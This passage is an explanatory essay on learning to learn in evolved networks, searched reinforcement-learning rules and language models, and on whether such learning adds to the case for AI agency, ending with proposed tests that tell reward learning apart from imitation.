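In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2023) evolved networks of 70 neurons that learn a task by changing their own connections. In every task, the network receives two signals in turn, each either 0 or 1, and must output 0 or 1 after a short delay. There are four possible pairs of signals, and the correct output for each pair can be 0 or 1, which makes 2⁴ = 16 tasks. In one task, called delayed match to sample, the correct output is 1 if the signals are the same and 0 if they differ.

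The model has three nested loops. Over 1,000 generations, evolution adjusts each connection's inborn strength and plasticity. During a life of 400 trials on a single task, rewards change the connections. Within a trial, the network's activity must hold the first signal until the second arrives.

The part of a connection's strength that the network learns, p, starts at 0 and changes after each trial:

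p ← p + ηRH

Here η is the learning rate, 0.03, and R is the network's error with a minus sign. The program sometimes pushes a neuron's activity up or down at random, and H is roughly the push multiplied by the input arriving through the connection at that moment. Suppose an upward push gives H = 0.2 and the error on that trial is 0.2. The connection changes by 0.03 × (−0.2) × 0.2 = −0.0012. On another trial a downward push gives H = −0.2 and the error is 0.8, so the change is 0.03 × (−0.8) × (−0.2) = +0.0048. Overall the connection gets stronger, because the upward push went with the smaller error. As in the standard dopamine account, every connection receives the same number, R.

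Miconi evolved networks on 14 tasks, withholding the matching task and its mirror image. Networks with random connections and uniform plasticity hardly learned the matching task, but the evolved networks learned it within a lifetime. When Miconi switched plasticity off throughout, the networks that evolved learned neither the training tasks nor an easier withheld task. These small networks therefore needed all three loops. But the new task had the same form as the old ones, and Miconi accepts that holding one signal in memory is closer to "learning to memorize" than to learning in general.

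This is the closest artificial match to the brain's levels, but important parts are missing. Each network is given only one task in its lifetime, so it can't get better from one problem to the next as Harlow's monkeys did. The experimenter defined the error, whereas evolution shaped an animal's rewards. Selection was also based only on the last 100 trials, so mistakes in the first 300 didn't affect selection, while an animal's early mistakes may kill it.

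The networks also avoid the genomic bottleneck. They inherit two numbers for each of 4,900 connections, which is more information than they could learn. In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021) attached the inherited numbers to neurons instead. If 100 neurons connect to 100 others, a common type of rule with four numbers per connection needs 40,000 numbers, and theirs needs 800. Their networks started each life with random connections and learned to find their way through new mazes. In very difficult mazes, a network with about 1,300 inherited numbers did better than one with over 20,000 that learned only through changes in its neurons' activity. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest this is because a network of n neurons can store what it learns in about n² connections, but in only n levels of activity.

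### Learning rules found by search

People wrote the learning rule that DQN uses. The web page *disco rl* describes an automatic search for a better one, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report in their *Nature* article "Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms".

1. Many programs play games at the same time. Each produces a policy and some extra predictions, whose meaning nobody specifies.
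2. A separate network, the meta-network, takes in these outputs and the rewards, and determines how each program's policy and predictions should change. All the programs share it, and at first it is random.
3. The researchers measure how well the programs do after learning this way. They then calculate which small change to the meta-network would have led to better results, and make that change.
4. When the search ends, they fix the meta-network and use it to train new programs in other environments.

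The resulting rule is called DiscoRL. Some of the extra predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards, and others about how random the policy's choices would be later.

Disco57, one version of the rule, came from a search on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier rule designed by people. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is usually random play and 1 is a human player's level. Because the search used the same games, the score doesn't show that the rule works elsewhere. Better evidence comes from Disco57's good results on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments that the search had not used. Oh and colleagues then added these collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games, Crafter,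 NetHack and Sokoban. The rule improved as the search included more varied environments.

According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which describes a smaller search of the same kind, Disco57 took about 600 million steps of play per game, or 34.2 billion in all. Each program learned for 20 to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it, so the total amounts to between 170 and 1,700 lifetimes.

The search corresponds to natural selection, the rule to an inborn learning rule, and each program's training to a lifetime of plasticity. But the rewards come from the games, and a program that loses starts again. The environments also didn't contain partners that were learning at the same time, whereas an animal's companions learn alongside it. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) treats how well the rule works with such a partner as an open question and tests Disco103 on it.

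### How language models learn from a prompt

Language models' in-context learning resembles that of Wang and colleagues' bandit networks, but on a much larger scale. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one view of how it works, in which training gives a model the ability to run various learning algorithms, which it then runs on its prompt. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two candidates for these algorithms: Bayesian inference about which task the model faces, and a form of gradient descent.

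Gradient descent normally changes weights, but activity can do the same calculation. Suppose a prompt shows that 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, and asks what 3 becomes. A program could fit the rule y = wx, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 gives w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, and so an answer of 6. A simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can instead add up the earlier answers, giving more weight to those whose inputs have a larger product with the new input:

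0.2 × (1 × 3) × 2 + 0.2 × (2 × 3) × 4 = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6

The result is the same without any change to the weights. Much of the evidence for this account comes from transformers trained specifically on problems of this sort, so it shows what such networks can do but doesn't establish what a large language model does with ordinary text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, play a simple game. The model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then left or right again for a reward. Within 30 rounds it often found the best route. The researchers used a second network to break the model's activity into simpler features, one of which correlated with the reward prediction error δ (r = 0.58). When they switched that feature off, the model played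 worse and its choices looked less like those of a program that learns from δ.

This is good causal evidence that something like a reward prediction error helps the model learn, but not that the model wants the reward. Similar features appeared in another experiment, where Llama only had to predict the moves of a different program that was learning to cross a grid. They also appeared when Llama learned which words tended to follow one another in a sequence with no rewards.

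In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) compare units in language models to neurons in the brain. They found a few units, which they call value neurons, whose activity predicts whether a model will solve a problem. The activity of others, which they call dopamine neurons, tracks how much each paragraph of reasoning changes the chance of success. Silencing 1 per cent of the units in a single layer, chosen as value neurons, cut one model's score on mathematics problems from 75 to 20 per cent on average, while silencing random units made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues consider this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen units may have unusually large activity, so that silencing them does more general damage. The name "dopamine neurons" also overstates the resemblance to the brain, because dopamine changes synapses in the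 standard account, while these units change no weights.

### Do language models learn from rewards in their prompts?

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that AI systems with learned ways of learning do resemble the brain in what matters for agency. In one experiment, the model GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 give (7 − 8/8) × 4. Each new prompt included all earlier attempts, with GPT-4.1's own score for each step. The instructions alternated between trying something different and building on the best attempts so far. Within 50 attempts, the model solved 90 per cent of the problems, compared with 49 per cent when it made separate attempts and the best one was kept.

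Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of claim more directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They kept a model's earlier attempts in the prompt but reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts looked best. A model that learned from reward should have got worse, but the one they followed over many attempts improved almost as much as it did with the true scores. It also improved with random scores or none. They then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at programming problems. A model improved and did better with true scores than with either random or reversed ones in only 14 of 360 cases.

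The models seemed mainly to imitate what they saw. Without examples, one model wrote a particular failed program 0.7 per cent of the time. After seeing the program, it did so 3.1 per cent of the time, and also showing it the program's low score reduced this only to 2.5 per cent.

These results show that improvement over repeated attempts isn't enough to establish learning from reward. But they don't refute Song and colleagues, who also asked a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training had ended. The model's only information about each real abstract was a score for how closely each attempt matched it, yet the model kept improving over 200 attempts. Copying earlier attempts regardless of their scores could hardly have produced this improvement. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in a prompt, so the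 ability to learn this way may depend on the model and the task.

### Weights that change during use

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with fixed weights to a person with amnesia, as Byrnes does, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes in-context learning in similar terms. Behrouz and colleagues designed a system called Hope, whose groups of weights change at different speeds, so that some adapt quickly and others preserve what they have learned for longer.

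*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps training while it reads. It predicts each next piece of text, and after about 1,000 pieces it adjusts some of its weights to reduce its errors. Before this, an outer loop chooses starting weights that lead to good predictions after such adjustments. In a small demonstration, training during reading helped little with ordinary starting weights. With weights chosen by the outer loop, a network that otherwise had no memory did almost as well as one that could look back over the whole text. The model resembles the evolved networks that inherited a readiness to learn rather than the knowledge itself.

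*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) explains that in models of this type, the fast-changing weights apply to only one stretch of text while the slow ones stay fixed, so nothing learned from one text carries over to the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reviews attempts to make such learning permanent, including a "sleep" phase that transfers what a model has learned from its prompt into its long-term weights.

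Each change to the weights could also damage earlier knowledge, a problem that an animal faces too as it learns throughout its life. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) proposes a test in which a model trains on 20 facts one at a time and then has to answer questions about all the earlier ones.

### What is missing?

| System | Closest process in animals | Source of reward | How long learning lasts | What errors cost |
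|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miconi's networks | Plasticity that evolution has shaped | The experimenter | One life of 400 trials | Nothing until the last 100 trials |
| Programs trained with DiscoRL | A lifetime of learning by an inborn rule | The game | All later play, unless training changes it | A lower score, then a new game |
| A language model learning from a prompt | Fast learning by prefrontal activity | The prompt, if there is any | Until the prompt is gone | A worse answer |
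| Tandon's model | Plasticity from prepared starting connections | None | One text | Worse predictions |

None of these systems has needs, meaning supplies it must maintain to keep existing. They also lack the rat's separate circuits for habits and goal-directed actions. These features can be simulated, since Ackley and Littman's creatures inherited their own standards of what was good, and Dulberg and colleagues' creature had a separate learner for each of four needs. But the systems that learn most like the brain still differ greatly from it in the purpose of their learning.

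Some of the missing features matter more for agency than others. K.C. could weigh present against future rewards despite his amnesia, so a language model's lack of lasting memory doesn't by itself rule out agency. That lack does limit what the model could pursue without notes or other outside help. Needs matter more on the view that an agent must maintain itself, but Butlin's account doesn't require them.

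### Does learning to learn add to the case for agency?

Butlin counts DQN as an agent even after it stops learning, so a learned learner should be compared with a trained program like DQN rather than with a thermostat. Suppose someone swaps the left and right controls of a game that both systems have mastered. With its weights fixed, DQN keeps making the moves that used to work, unless its training covered such a swap. The learned learner may detect the change and reach the same place with the opposite moves. Reaching the same outcome by new means is a good sign that a system is pursuing that outcome, and learning makes this possible in more situations than any fixed set of habits could cover.

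Another argument starts from Dretske's requirement that a creature has reasons of its own only if learning during its life connected its internal states to its behaviour. If training corresponds to evolution, DQN with fixed weights is like an insect that inherited its responses, and only a system that still learns after training can have reasons of its own. If training corresponds to a lifetime, DQN has already met the requirement. The argument therefore depends on which comparison is right, and the facts about AI don't settle that.

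Shah's objection to the bandit networks suggests that the contrast is less deep than it looks. A learner with fixed weights is itself a policy that takes its whole history into account. In principle, a long enough table could list the right move after every possible history. In one of Miconi's tasks, each trial has four possible pairs of signals and two possible answers, so there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, histories after ten trials. A network with a few thousand connections can't store such a table, so it must use a more compact method. It is therefore reasonable to say that the network really learns, but a compact method need not serve a goal. Tandon's model, for example, learns efficiently as it reads but only predicts text.

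Who or what produced the learning rule also seems to make no difference to agency. If a programmer had written DiscoRL by hand and used it to train a second, identical program, the two programs would respond to rewards in the same way and have learned from the same experience. It would be strange to call only one of them an agent. Räz might reply that the designers' choices determine less of the program's behaviour when a search finds the rule, but the program didn't choose the search either.

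Learning to learn adds to the evidence for agency when it lets a system pursue an outcome more flexibly, but adds little when it only improves the system's predictions or imitation. Several experiments could help distinguish these cases.

- **Reverse the reward.** If a system is learning from reward, reversing the scores should change which actions it repeats. An imitator will go on much as before, as most of Kwon and colleagues' models did.
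- **Devalue an outcome.** As with the rats, see whether the system stops working for a reward that has lost its value before it receives that reward again. The system's training must not have included such changes, or it may only have learned a response to them.
- **Separate the signal from the outcome.** Give the system a false score while it can still see the real result. Unlike the network in the simulation of the rats' levers, a system that could see both would reveal which of them its learning served.
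- **Erase the recent learning.** Clear the prompt or reset the fast weights, then watch what the system does in a new situation. If it pursues the same outcome and has lost only its knowledge of how to get it, the goal came from its earlier training. If it no longer pursues the outcome at all, the recent learning had supplied the goal as well as the means, which an ordinary policy with fixed responses could not do.
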